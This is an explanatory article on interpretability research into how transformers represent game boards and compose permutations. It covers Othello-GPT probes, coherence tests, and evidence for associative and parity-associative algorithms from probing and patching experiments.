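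- **Compression precision:** Two lists lead to the same board. The model generates 30 continuations after one list, and passes only if it would accept all of them after the other.
- **Distinction precision:** Two lists lead to different boards. Of the continuations that the model accepts after only the first, how many are really legal on only the first board?
- **Distinction recall:** Of the continuations that are really legal on only the first board, how many does the model accept after only the first list?

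They applied the test to Li's two models.

| | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression precision | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Distinction precision | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

The model trained on random games passes easily. The championship model fails, and scores no better than an untrained network on compression.

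That zero probably exaggerates the problem. A model trained on human games can predict better by treating the same board differently depending on the moves that led to it, because those moves carry information about the players, as Karvonen's skill probe shows. The model could easily give a legal but poor move a probability of 1.5% after one move list and 0.5% after another, and one such case among 30 long continuations is enough to fail.

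A second experiment avoids this objection by testing legality directly. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of each model's moves with random legal ones and counted the games it completed without an illegal move. With no replacements, both models completed every game. When each move had a 10% chance of replacement, the model trained on random games completed 97%, but the one trained on championship games completed 5%.

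The championship model was already known to make illegal predictions 5.17% of the time on ordinary games. At that rate, it would get through 60 moves without an error in only about 4% of games, so the apparent collapse is less surprising than the 100% without replacements. If the model always plays its top prediction, it may reach 100% by repeating a few familiar games.

So for Othello, the coherence tests and the probes mostly agree. The championship model had about six squares wrong per board, while the other model had a nearly complete board and treated different move sequences that led to the same board alike. The results of the two kinds of test differ more in the same team's experiments on transformers trained from scratch on Manhattan taxi routes. For one of these models, a probe identified the current intersection 91% of the time and nearly every predicted turn was legal, but compression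 precision was only 0.10. An accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee that a model treats equivalent histories alike.

We can't conclude that training on human games never produces a coherent board, since the championship model was trained on less than a hundredth as many games as Karvonen's chess models. Karvonen's models would be good subjects for the same tests.

### What pretraining adds

None of these models had been trained on language before training on games. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) came closer to general-purpose models by training seven language-model designs on Othello, each with and without pretraining. The table gives the percentage of top predictions that were illegal moves for four of these designs, by number of random training games. The first number in each cell is for the model without pretraining, and the second is for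 the pretrained model after fine-tuning.

| Model | 2,000 games | 20,000 | 200,000 | 2 million | About 24 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 49.2 / 74.4 | 26.8 / 32.4 | 13.6 / 19.9 | 10.4 / 14.1 | both under 0.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 35.6 / 70.3 | 23.7 / 25.4 | 21.2 / 45.0 | 7.7 / 8.7 | both under 0.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.1 / 74.6 | 35.4 / 41.5 | 16.9 / 33.4 | 10.2 / 7.6 | both under 0.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.2 / 33.8 | 34.4 / 30.6 | 17.7 / 18.2 | 8.3 / 7.7 | both under 0.1 |

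Pretraining mostly slowed learning. With the four smaller amounts of data, the pretrained version did worse in 24 of 28 comparisons across the seven designs. With all the data, there was no difference. In the boxes test, by contrast, T5 learned the task only if it had been pretrained. This is probably because the box puzzles are in English, while the 60 Othello symbols are unrelated to anything in the pretraining text.

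The comparison between versions with and without pretraining is less clear for the largest models, Llama 2 and Mistral. Yuan and Søgaard describe training only small modules added to these models and leaving the other weights fixed. Without pretraining, most of the weights would therefore stay random, which makes the good results of that version hard to explain.

They also argue that the models learned the layout of the board. They found that a linear map could align one model's final-layer vectors with another's, with average similarities between 69% and 97%. But two models could be similar because both record the latest moves, without either recording the colours of the discs. They also compared only versions trained on 20,000 games without pretraining, and did not probe for the state of each square. So the study shows that fine-tuned language models can learn to predict legal Othello moves,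 but not whether they represent the board as Othello-GPT does.

Outsiders can't examine the hidden representations of closed models, which is why Harang and colleagues had GPT-4o write out chess positions. The coherence tests still work on these models because they need only a model's answers. Vafa and colleagues gave prompted models clues about which of three people sat in which seat. Two sets of clues that leave the same seating arrangements possible should allow the same further clues. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues but was consistent across equivalent sets only 21% of the time. The best model, Qwen 1.5 110B, reached 53%.

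Ordinary mistakes could partly explain these scores. The test compares five pairs of judgements and fails a model for a single disagreement, so a model that got one judgement in ten wrong at random would pass only about 37% of the time.

### How Othello-GPT works out the board

Othello-GPT has to recompute the board from the list of moves at each move, with the help of partial results from earlier positions in the list. It has only eight layers, so it can't apply up to 60 moves one after another, as Nanda and colleagues point out. It also can't reuse the finished board from the previous move and change a few discs, because that board is complete only in the upper layers, which the lower layers at the next move can't access.

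The model first computes which squares are occupied, which is easier than computing the colours of the discs. After the first attention step, a probe can tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. Some attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others only to the opponent's. Probes for colour become more accurate over several layers, and Cao and colleagues found that probe accuracy was nearly level over the last three. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes succeed even on an Othello-GPT with a single layer, although deeper layers represent the board more clearly.

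A deeper model doesn't necessarily represent the board in an earlier layer. In Karvonen's 8-layer chess model, probe accuracy peaked at layer 6, while the 16-layer model didn't reach a similar level until layer 12. The larger model apparently computed the board state over more layers instead of finishing early and using the remaining layers to choose a move.

Researchers who examined individual neurons in 2024 concluded that Othello-GPT probably works out disc colours using many local rules. One neuron in the second layer, for example, roughly follows this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours", meaning that they belong to the player who just moved. Other neurons are needed for the same pattern elsewhere on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong because it doesn't check who owns the discs on B4 and C4, and later layers then have to correct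 the error.

Choosing legal moves seems to work similarly. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal, and neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. The results don't rule out that the model also uses a more general method.

This is evidence against the model applying one compact set of rules everywhere, but not against it representing the board. The local rules contribute to the same "mine" and "yours" directions that the probes read, and together they usually produce the right answer. The represented board also changes where it should. Cao and colleagues compared moves that flip exactly one disc with other legal moves from the same position that leave that disc alone. The probe's log-odds for the disc's owner differed by about 14, which means the odds differed by a factor of more than a million.

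The model may not rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. In the second half of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This differs from the two-step procedure described in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the model updates the board and then uses it to predict moves. When few empty squares are left, most are legal moves, so a rough rule may be enough. The board still matters at this stage, since editing it after move 30 changed the predictions almost as reliably as editing it earlier in the game.

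Othello may also encourage local rules because its moves are hard to combine in advance. Two swaps of cups combine into the same reshuffle whatever order the cups were in, but the combined effect of two Othello moves depends on the colours already on the board, which determine which discs flip. A model that tracks permutations can therefore use shortcuts that are of little help to Othello-GPT.

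## By what algorithms could a transformer combine a sequence of permutations?

Two swaps combine into a single reshuffle that works for any starting order of the cups, so a transformer doesn't have to apply swaps one at a time. In their permutation study, Li and colleagues describe four algorithms it could use: sequential, parallel, associative and parity-associative. The algorithms need different numbers of layers and store their partial results in different places, so researchers can look for these differences inside a trained model.

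A short cup game is enough to compare them. Three cups start in the order A B C, and someone makes four swaps:

| Update | Positions swapped | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| a0 | first and second | B A C |
| a1 | second and third | B C A |
| a2 | first and third | A C B |
| a3 | first and second | C A B |

Each update is one token, numbered from 0. At every position t, the model has to give s_t, the state after update a_t. For example, s_3 is C A B. In the rules below, h(t, l) is what position t holds after layer l, and layer 0 is the input.

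### Sequential: one update per layer

The sequential algorithm works down the table line by line:

- h(t, l) = a_t while l < t
- h(t, l) = s_(t−1) a_t = s_t when l = t, and the same from then on

Position t holds only its own update until layer t, which fetches the finished state from the previous position and applies the update to it. In the cup game, position 0 has B A C from the start, position 1 gets B C A in layer 1, position 2 gets A C B in layer 2, and position 3 gets C A B in layer 3.

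*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) explains that the method uses up a transformer's depth because each update moves the state one layer higher. A hundred updates take 99 layers, since the first state needs no computation.

### Associative: doubling the span

The first two swaps together move the left cup to the right end and the other two cups one place left. The last two swaps have the same effect, since they take A B C to C B A and then to B C A. The whole game therefore repeats this rotation twice, taking A B C to B C A and then to C A B.

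Grouping the swaps in pairs doesn't change the result, because composition is associative, but reordering them can. If a2 comes before a1, the game ends in B C A.

The associative algorithm applies this idea at every position at once:

- h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1) · h(t, l − 1) if t ≥ 2^(l−1)
- h(t, l) = h(t, l − 1) otherwise

After layer l, position t holds the combined effect of the last 2^l updates, or all the updates so far if there are fewer. The table shows which updates each position has combined in the cup game, and the order those updates would produce starting from A B C.

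| Position | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a0: B A C | a0: B A C | a0: B A C |
| 1 | a1: A C B | a0 a1: B C A | a0 a1: B C A |
| 2 | a2: C B A | a1 a2: B C A | a0 a1 a2: A C B |
| 3 | a3: B A C | a2 a3: B C A | a0 a1 a2 a3: C A B |

(The published rule has position t combine only while l ≤ log2(t + 1). That limit has to be rounded up, or position 2 would never include a0.)

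At layer 1, position 2 holds B C A, which is the combined effect of a1 and a2. The cups are in the order A C B at that point in the game, but position 2 doesn't yet include a0. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, stress that the intermediate results are transformations rather than states. Someone who looked only for states would find none in most positions until late in the computation.

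Combining transformations requires more information than following one object. A person playing the shell game can follow one cup and ignore the rest, because the cup's current place and the next swap determine its next place. The associative algorithm can't do this. If the first half of a game moves the left cup to the middle, we need to know where the second half sends the middle cup, so recording only where each half sends the left cup isn't enough. With five objects, combining halves requires distinguishing 120 permutations, rather than the five places needed to follow one object. Zhang and Li (2026) prove more generally, in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, that some partial records work for step-by-step updating but not for combining separate parts of a sequence.

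The method comes from parallel computing, where it is known as an associative scan. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) traces it to Hillis and Steele (1986) and Blelloch (1990). It takes less time than the sequential algorithm but more work. For 100 updates, the rule above combines permutations 573 times in seven rounds, while the sequential algorithm combines them 99 times, one at a time.

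### How many layers does doubling take?

One layer per round is an idealisation. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that 4⌈log2 n⌉ + 5 layers are enough for a general class of problems that includes composing n permutations.

| Updates | Sequential | Doubling, one layer per round | Doubling, Merrill and Sabharwal's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 13 |
| 100 | 99 | 7 | 33 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 | 45 |
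| 1,000,000 | 999,999 | 20 | 85 |

For a 32-layer model, the proof guarantees only 64 updates, not the four billion that one layer per round would allow. Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 for this depth, but that figure omits the rounding in their formula. A better construction might need fewer layers, so 64 isn't an upper limit.

Their experiments suggest that the number of layers needed in practice is closer to the proof's figure than to the ideal. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers from scratch on even permutations of five objects, and recorded the longest sequence on which the best model of each depth was at least 95% accurate. Each doubling of that length took about 4.8 more layers. For long sequences, this is still far better than one layer per update, but a model of ordinary depth can be expected to handle only much shorter sequences than the ideal would allow.

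### Parallel: counting instead of combining

For three cups there is an algorithm whose number of layers doesn't depend on the length of the sequence at all. If l_P is the number of layers it needs, then:

- h(t, l) = a_t, plus some partial counts, while l < l_P
- h(t, l) = s_t from layer l_P on, for every t

It treats each update as a rotation of the row to the left by 0, 1 or 2 places, followed by a reversal if the update is odd. For example, rotating A B C by one place gives B C A, and reversing that gives A C B, which is the original row with the second and third cups swapped. The four updates in the game rotate the row by 2, 1, 0 and 2 places, and each then reverses it.

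A reversal changes the direction of every later rotation, so the signs alternate here. The total is 2 − 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which is the same as 2 because three places make a full turn. The four reversals cancel, so the result is A B C rotated by two places, which gives C A B, the right answer.

Every part of this sum can be computed without first computing an earlier state, but the order of the updates still matters because it determines the signs. The first two swaps give 2 − 1 = 1, or B C A, while the same swaps in the opposite order give 1 − 2 = −1, or C A B.

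Transformers are well suited to counting. In a construction by Liu and colleagues, a single layer computes parity. Its attention, spread evenly over the earlier positions, counts the odd updates, and its feed-forward network converts the count to "even" or "odd". Even this simple method doesn't automatically extend to longer sequences, because a network that has learned the answer separately for each count may fail on counts absent from its training data.

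Without some structure of this kind, combining the whole sequence at once is infeasible. There are about 6 × 10^77 sequences of 100 permutations of three cups, far too many to memorise. Splitting the work into ten layers of ten updates each would still leave about 60 million combinations per block, or about 6 × 10^20 with five objects. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) finds that two-layer networks that compose a whole sequence in one go need a width that grows exponentially with its length.

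Nobody knows a constant-depth method for combining permutations of five objects, and an approximate one wouldn't be much easier to find. Under a slightly stronger form of the assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ, *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can do only negligibly better than guessing one of the 60 possible results on long random sequences of even permutations of five objects.

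### Parity-associative: a head start from counting

For any number of objects, counting the odd permutations in a sequence gives part of the answer, the parity of the final permutation. The cup game has four swaps, each of them odd, so the final permutation is even. That leaves three of the six possible orders: A B C, B C A and C A B.

Knowing which swaps took place, but not their order, gives only the parity. The four swaps include the same one twice, so they can be made in twelve different orders. Four of these end in A B C, four in B C A and four in C A B.

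Zhang and Li prove that this holds more generally. For three or five objects, parity is the only information about the result that a model can always recover without knowing the order of the updates. Such a model may still guess slightly better in particular cases, but the advantage soon becomes negligible. After 20 random permutations of three cups, their bound limits its accuracy to less than 0.3 percentage points above one in three.

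Parity helps much less with five objects than with three, because a model that guesses among the states with the right parity is correct one time in 60 instead of one in three.

The parity-associative algorithm gets the parity by counting and the rest of the answer by doubling. Li and colleagues, who know of no earlier proposal for it, give each position two stores, ε for the parity and κ for whatever else identifies the permutation:

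- h(t, l) = (ε(t, l), κ(t, l))
- ε(t, l) = the parity of s_t, from an early layer on
- κ(t, l) = comp(κ(t − 2^(l−1), l − 1), κ(t, l − 1)), where comp combines the remaining information about two stretches

For the cups, κ could be the number of places in the rotation. The first two swaps give 2 − 1 = 1, and the last two give 0 − 2 = −2, which is also 1 modulo 3, so the total is 2. An even permutation with a rotation of 2 is C A B, whereas an odd one would be B A C.

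Li and colleagues deliberately leave comp vague, since trained models might store the remaining information in various ways. With the cups, a rotation of 1 followed by another rotation of 1 makes 2 if the first stretch is even, but 0 if it is odd, because the reversal changes the direction of the second rotation. So comp needs parity as well as the two values of κ. The same is true for five objects, since Zhang and Li's work implies that parity is the only partial record, for three or five objects, that can be combined without further information.

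The early parity doesn't save any rounds of doubling, so 100 updates still take seven rounds. This is more work than three cups require, since their signed rotations could be added up as in the parallel algorithm, but no such shortcut is available for five objects.

### What probes should find

Suppose that a researcher trains a probe on each layer to read s_t from position t, using sequences of T = 100 updates. Li and colleagues predict that it can read a share of about l/T of the states after layer l of the sequential algorithm, and 2^l/T for the associative one. The table gives the number of finished states among the 100 positions, which is also the percentage. (The sequential numbers are one higher than l because position 0 starts with its state.)

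| After layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Associative | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 100 | 100 |

With the parallel algorithm, nearly all the states become readable at the same early layer, whether the sequence is short or long. The parity-associative algorithm finishes computing states at the same rate as the associative one, but a second probe, trained to read only parity, should be almost perfect after the first few layers.

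That second probe is essential for telling the last two apart with five objects. A probe also gets some unfinished states right by guessing, and knowing the parity improves its guesses. After layer 5, with 32 states finished and 68 unfinished, the expected accuracy is:

| Objects | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| 5 | 32.6% | 33.1% |

These figures assume random updates, for which the combined effect of the last 32 says nothing about the state if earlier ones are missing.

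A parity probe can also fail when the model's activations contain the parity. If a model represented the six orders of the cups as the corners of a hexagon, with even and odd orders alternating, a linear probe could identify every corner, but no straight line would separate the even corners from the odd ones. Under the associative algorithm, the parity probe's accuracy may therefore rise along with the state probe's or stay near 50% throughout.

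### What patching should find

In the patching test, the clean and corrupted sequences differ only in a0. The researcher restores the clean hidden representations at positions 0 to t after some layer to see how many positions it takes to recover the clean final answer. A chart of the results, with positions across and layers down, should have a different shape for each algorithm.

In the sequential algorithm, the effect of a0 has reached position l after layer l, and the final answer depends on the activation there. Restoring fewer than l + 1 positions therefore doesn't change the answer. The number required grows by one with each layer, so in a grid of layers and positions, the cells where patching works form a triangle.

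In the parallel algorithm, restoring position 0 is enough before the counting happens. Afterwards, the last position already holds the answer and no longer uses the other positions, so patching works only if it includes the last position. The successful cells form an L, with a band across the early layers and a strip down the final position.

With the **associative** algorithm and 64 updates, the number of positions to restore doubles at each layer, from 1 at layer 0 to 64 at layer 6, so the boundary is an exponential curve. Real charts may be less smooth. For example, the blocks don't fit evenly into a sequence of 100 updates, so the rule above gives 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 36 and 100.

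**Parity-associative.** The pattern depends on whether the two versions of a0 have the same parity. In the cup game, replacing the first swap with a swap of the second and third cups changes the final order from C A B to B C A, both of which are even. Both runs have the right parity, so restoring the clean answer requires only the remaining information, and the boundary is the exponential curve.

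Replacing the first swap with a one-place rotation instead gives A C B, which is odd. Once the last position has computed this parity, restoring earlier positions can't correct it. The model might recover the right rotation and still answer B A C, the odd order with the same rotation as C A B. Patching then works fully only if it is done in the early layers or includes the last position, as in the parallel algorithm. If half of the test pairs have matching parities, the chart averaged over all pairs shows full recovery in an L-shaped region and about 50% recovery in the rest of the area above the exponential curve.

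Li and colleagues call these patterns necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm. Probes and patching show how far information has moved by each layer, but different computations can move it at the same rate. A model that had memorised the results of many short blocks could produce the same exponential curve as one with a general rule for composing permutations. Ruling an algorithm out is easier. If a probe can read the state after 50 updates from a 12-layer model, that model can't be applying one update per layer, because it would have reached only the thirteenth update.

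## Which of these algorithms do language models learn?

Li and colleagues trained language models to compose permutations, then examined their internals for the patterns expected from each algorithm. They generated a million different sequences of 100 permutations, for three objects and for five, and set aside a tenth of them for analysis. Most of their experiments start from Pythia-160M, a small open model with 12 layers and 160 million parameters, pretrained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. They fine-tuned it to give the state after every permutation, making 20 passes through the data.

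All of the models in the study were trained on permutations, some from scratch and others by fine-tuning after pretraining. None had to solve the task from a prompt alone, so the results show what language models can learn to do, not what they already do.

The input contains only the updates, not the model's earlier answers, so the model has to compute each state within its layers. It can't get far by remembering training sequences either. If the permutations are random, a new sequence has almost always diverged from every training sequence by the fourth update with five objects, and by about the ninth with three.

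The fine-tuned models were almost perfect on new sequences of up to 100 updates. Pythia-160M did this with 12 layers, far fewer than the 33 that Merrill and Sabharwal's proof requires.

### Patching separates two groups of models

Li and colleagues changed the first update and used patching to measure how many positions they had to restore at each depth to undo the change. In every model they examined closely this way, that number grew roughly exponentially with depth, as expected if the model combines neighbouring updates in a tree.

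The models differed in how they handled parity. In one group, the chart looked the same whether or not the two versions of the first update had the same parity. This fits the associative algorithm, which computes parity only as part of the state. In the other group, pairs with matching parity gave the exponential curve, while pairs with opposite parity gave nearly the L shape of a parallel computation. When Li and colleagues restored early positions after the model had computed parity, the answer moved towards the clean one but kept the wrong parity. The parity-associative algorithm specifically predicts this result, which would be hard to explain if the model treated parity like any other part of the answer.

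Both patterns appeared with three objects and with five. Two models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes ended up in different groups. Within a model, the charts varied little across 200 pairs of three-object sequences.

Li and colleagues also replaced hidden representations with zeros. If the model follows the ideal algorithm, then after layer 3 the last of 100 positions holds the combined effect of the last eight updates, so zeroing the seven positions before it should not change the final answer. The answer should depend only on every eighth position, counting back from the last, which makes 13 of the 100 in total. After layer 4, it should depend only on every sixteenth.

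In both groups of models, deleting a single position in an early layer generally did serious damage. In later layers, the positions that mattered were further and further apart, and near the top no single position mattered except the last, which the researchers did not delete because the answer is built there. They could also delete longer and longer stretches just before the last position without changing the answer. A harmless deletion shows that the model no longer needed that position. A harmful one is less informative, because deletion replaces a position's vector with zeros, which does not occur in normal use and could disrupt the computation for other reasons.

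### What probes could read

Linear probes divided the models in the same way. In all the models, the share of states a probe could read rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer. In the parity-associative models, a second probe could read the state's parity many layers before the full state could be read. In the associative models, it could read parity only in the final layer or not at all. A linear probe can miss parity even when a model represents the full state, for instance if even and odd orders alternate around a hexagon.

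Every model with associative patching results also had associative probing results, and vice versa. Probe accuracy was also very stable. When Li and colleagues trained ten probes on different parts of the three-object data, the standard deviation of their accuracy was below 0.001 at every layer.

Patching suggests that the parity-associative models compute parity in layers 3 to 5. For three objects, a breakdown of the probe results puts this at around layer 2, where the probe gives the right answer a probability of about one third. We'd expect that if the model had computed only the parity by then, because three of the six states have the right parity.

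Small differences like this one shouldn't worry us much. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested several small sequence models and found that the layer where a probe reads a fact most accurately can differ from the layer where the model depends on that fact most. In every pretrained model that Jiang fine-tuned, the probe was most accurate several layers after the layer where removing the probe's direction did the most damage.

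### A prism with six corners

In parity-associative models tracking three objects, the hidden representations of the six states form a triangular prism near the last layer. The three even states are the corners of one triangle, and the three odd states are the corners of the other. The direction from one triangle to the other encodes parity. Besides parity, the models store which of the three edges between the triangles a state is on.

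Each edge joins an even state to an odd one, and the pairs differed between models. For example, swapping the first two digits would pair 123 with 213, 312 with 132 and 231 with 321. Li and colleagues suggest that models with different pairings may have learned to build permutations from different basic moves.

However, the pairings can't confirm this explanation, because any pairing a model learned would have fitted it. There are six ways to pair three even states with three odd ones, and in each, a fixed swap of either two places or two objects turns every state into its partner. The prism is better evidence, because in it parity and the rest of the state lie in separate directions, much as the parity-associative algorithm stores them separately.

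The results for five objects are less complete. In one parity-associative Pythia model, parity again had its own direction. The states also formed four clusters according to the position of the first object, with the fourth and fifth positions sharing a cluster, but many different states overlapped within each cluster. Three dimensions are too few to separate 120 states, so we don't know how this model stores the rest of the state.

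Deleting the parity direction and checking whether the model fails wouldn't show whether the model needs parity. After Jiang removed the direction that a probe had found, a new probe trained on the altered representations was as accurate as the original in nearly every case, because the same information was also present in other directions. Li and colleagues' patching experiments avoid this problem because they replace whole vectors.

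### Where the attention goes

Computing parity means counting odd permutations, and an attention head can help by attending to them and ignoring the even ones. To search for such heads, Li and colleagues scored every head by the percentage of sequence lengths at which it attends significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. They used lengths from 5 to 80 for three objects and from 5 to 50 for five objects. The table shows the three highest scores in each type of model, averaged over 100 sequences.

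| Objects | Type of model | Highest | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | parity-associative | 90.1% | 86.4% | 67.1% |
| 3 | associative | 3.3% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 | parity-associative | 83.6% | 80.6% | 50.3% |
| 5 | associative | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.2% |

The gap is very large, and the associative models' scores are low enough to be due to chance. The high-scoring heads are also early enough for later layers to use their results. They are in the first two layers of the three-object model and in the third and fourth layers of the five-object model. Some cover only part of the sequence. One head responded to odd permutations near the middle, for example, and another to those near the end, so the model seems to combine several heads to get its count. However, the scores only measure where the heads attend, and showing that the parity of the answer depends on them would require a further experiment.

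The attention patterns of the associative models look roughly like a tree, with each layer connecting positions further apart than the last. This is the weakest part of the evidence. The published drawings cover three sequences and include only connections with an attention weight above 0.95 that are also among the strongest at both ends. Even then, the trees have redundant and crossing branches. Li and colleagues suspect that several trees overlap. That is plausible, because the model has to answer at all 100 positions and each answer needs its own tree, but it also means that the drawings would be hard to interpret without the patching results.

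### What the experiments rule out

None of the models worked through the updates one at a time. With 12 layers and one update per layer, a model could compute only the first 13 states, but these models got all 100 right. A model that handled a fixed block of several updates in each layer would get further, but its patching boundary would be a straight line instead of the exponential curve found in these models.

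None of the models used a fully parallel method either. This is expected for five objects, since no such method is known. For three objects, there is a method that only counts, and the parity-associative models carry out its first stage. They could then add up the signed rotations in the next few layers, whatever the length of the sequence. Instead, they work out the rest of the state by combining neighbouring stretches of the sequence, as they would have to with five objects. So training doesn't necessarily find a shortcut, even when the architecture can carry it out.

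The two remaining algorithms are idealised descriptions. Li and colleagues expect the real computations to be messier and to depend on features of the input that neither algorithm includes. They also describe the parity-associative models' method for computing the rest of the state as brittle, and think it may rely partly on memorisation.

### Accuracy beyond 100 updates

Li and colleagues then tested the models on sequences of other lengths. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to about the length of the training sequences and then fell steeply. They defined the cutoff length as the length at which accuracy first drops below 98%, and measured it separately for the full state and for parity alone.

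The cutoffs for parity and state accuracy were equal in the associative models, but in the parity-associative models parity stayed accurate for much longer than the state did. The gap between the cutoffs matters more than their order, because a correct state always has the correct parity, so parity can't become inaccurate before the state does.

If a model made random mistakes, about half of its wrong answers for five objects would still have the right parity. Parity accuracy would then fall below 98% when state accuracy reached about 96%. Accuracy falls so steeply with length that parity and state would drop below 98% at practically the same length. A long stretch of lengths where the parity is right and the state is wrong means that the model computes them separately, and that counting carries over to longer sequences better than composing does.

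The associative models generally did better on longer sequences, but they too failed soon beyond their training lengths. Lack of depth can't be the reason, because 12 rounds of doubling would ideally cover 4,096 updates. The models learned a tree that works at familiar lengths but not at every length their layers allow.

### Parity first, or everything at once

Whether a model will end up associative or parity-associative shows early in training. Associative models improve at parity and at the full state together. Parity-associative models learn in two phases, first the parity of the state over all 100 updates and only then the state itself. Within each phase, they learn short sequences before long ones. Associative models tend to learn faster and end with a lower training loss.

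Parity is easy to learn, but with five objects it reduces the loss only a little. A model that guesses evenly among all 120 states has a loss of ln 120, or about 4.79. Learning parity reduces this to ln 60, or about 4.09, so a model can complete the first phase and still have most of its initial loss.

Li and colleagues hoped that starting with short sequences would favour the associative method, since parity may be less useful there. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 updates of each sequence, then on 25, 50 and finally all 100. This had no obvious effect on which method the models learned. After the stage with 25 updates, all five had mastered both parity and state at that length. The two types already separated at the next stage, when the two models that became associative extended their skill from 25 to 50 updates and the three that became parity-associative did not.

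### What decides which method a model learns

Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes, some from pretrained weights and some from scratch, with up to 12 orderings of the training data. They also tried several preparatory tasks. The table summarises the results for three objects.

| Model | Preparation | Method learned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, pretrained or from scratch | none | roughly half of each |
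| Pythia, pretrained | none | mostly associative |
| Pythia, from scratch | none | mostly parity-associative |
| Both, from scratch | predicting the next token in documents with topics | always associative |
| Both, from scratch | predicting the next token in random documents | same mix as without preparation |
| Both, from scratch | predicting parity | parity-associative |
| Pythia, pretrained | predicting parity | consistently parity-associative |

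Architecture and pretraining had a large effect on which algorithm a model learned, while model size made little difference. Among GPT-2 models, the two algorithms were about equally likely, and which one a model learned depended on the order of the data. These proportions are approximate, since an even split in 12 runs of a single model would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 20% and 80%. The pattern across sizes is therefore more reliable than any one figure. A few models fit neither type.

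The documents with topics consist only of the six permutations, used as words, and each document mixes four topics that favour different permutations. In one topic, for instance, about 94% of the words are the permutation 213. Nothing in these documents involves composing permutations, yet every model that started its training on them became associative. A second set of topics had the same effect.

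Random documents made no difference, so the effect must come from the statistical structure of the documents and not from next-token prediction as such. The topics in ordinary text can't fully explain why pretrained Pythia models are mostly associative, because GPT-2 also learned from ordinary text and pretraining didn't shift it either way. The architecture must matter too. Li and colleagues list some differences between the two designs, such as how they encode positions, but don't test which of them is responsible.

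It was easy to push models toward the parity-associative algorithm. A model that first learned to predict parity kept using it, even a pretrained Pythia model that would otherwise probably have become associative. An additional training signal that made an early layer represent parity had the same effect. Models usually handled longer sequences better if that signal also required the layer to preserve the original update. This suggests that parity-associative models are weaker partly because they lose information about individual updates while computing parity, though the experiment wasn't designed to test that.

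For these comparisons, the researchers sorted the models by their cutoff lengths after 10,000 training steps (about one and a half passes through the data) instead of probing and patching every one. This shortcut is sensible because the different kinds of evidence agreed well, but a model that was merely slow to learn the full state could look parity-associative at that point.

### Permutations in plain English

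In the experiments described so far, each permutation is a single symbol. The version of the study published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, adds a test in which the updates for three objects are English sentences, such as "Swap positions 2 and 3" or "Rotate the last item to the front". The model must give the final state at the last full stop. Li and colleagues trained Pythia-160M on this task twice, once starting from its pretrained weights and once from scratch.

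The pretrained model and the one trained from scratch both seem to combine the sentences in a tree. In both, the accuracy of the state probe rose exponentially through the layers, and patching gave the exponential curve expected of a tree. In the pretrained model, parity was readable well before the state, and the patching chart had the intermediate region that marks the parity-associative algorithm. This model also finished the computation in much earlier layers than the other. Li and colleagues suspect that it could use its knowledge of English, and perhaps an existing ability to track state. In the model trained from scratch, parity and state became readable together, which points to some associative method, though not necessarily the exact one they described.

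The opposite happened with symbols, where pretrained Pythia models were mostly associative and those trained from scratch were mostly parity-associative. The published charts show only one model of each kind, so the order of the data could explain the reversal. The effect of pretraining could also depend on how the task is written. Either way, we shouldn't expect pretrained Pythia models to be associative in general.

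This preliminary test is good evidence that the tree doesn't depend on having one symbol per update, but much weaker evidence about how a model follows a story. The wording is completely regular, with at most six possible instructions, and both models had trained on it. Also, a swap takes five tokens and a rotation takes seven, so patching up to a given token doesn't always cover the same number of updates in both sequences.

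### How far the findings reach

No other group seems to have repeated the full set of experiments, but Jiang provides a partial check. In small transformers trained from scratch on three-object permutations, the state became readable gradually over the layers, whereas in recurrent networks this happened almost entirely in the last layer. The transformers also did worse than the recurrent networks on sequences longer than those in training. Jiang's transformers were trained on sequences of 40 updates, which strict doubling would take six rounds to combine, but they had only four layers, so the result supports a gradual build-up but not the associative algorithm in particular.

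A more serious challenge is that Li and colleagues trained their models with the correct state after every update, 90 million times in each pass through the data. Ordinary text hardly ever provides this. *Learning State-Tracking from Code* argues that results from such training don't carry over to next-token prediction, which is how language models normally learn. It presents permutations as a record of an interactive programming session, in which commands that rearrange variables alternate with commands that print them. Recurrent networks capable of state tracking did very well in this format, but transformers still failed. If this result holds up, transformers may learn the tree algorithm only when the training data spells out the state.

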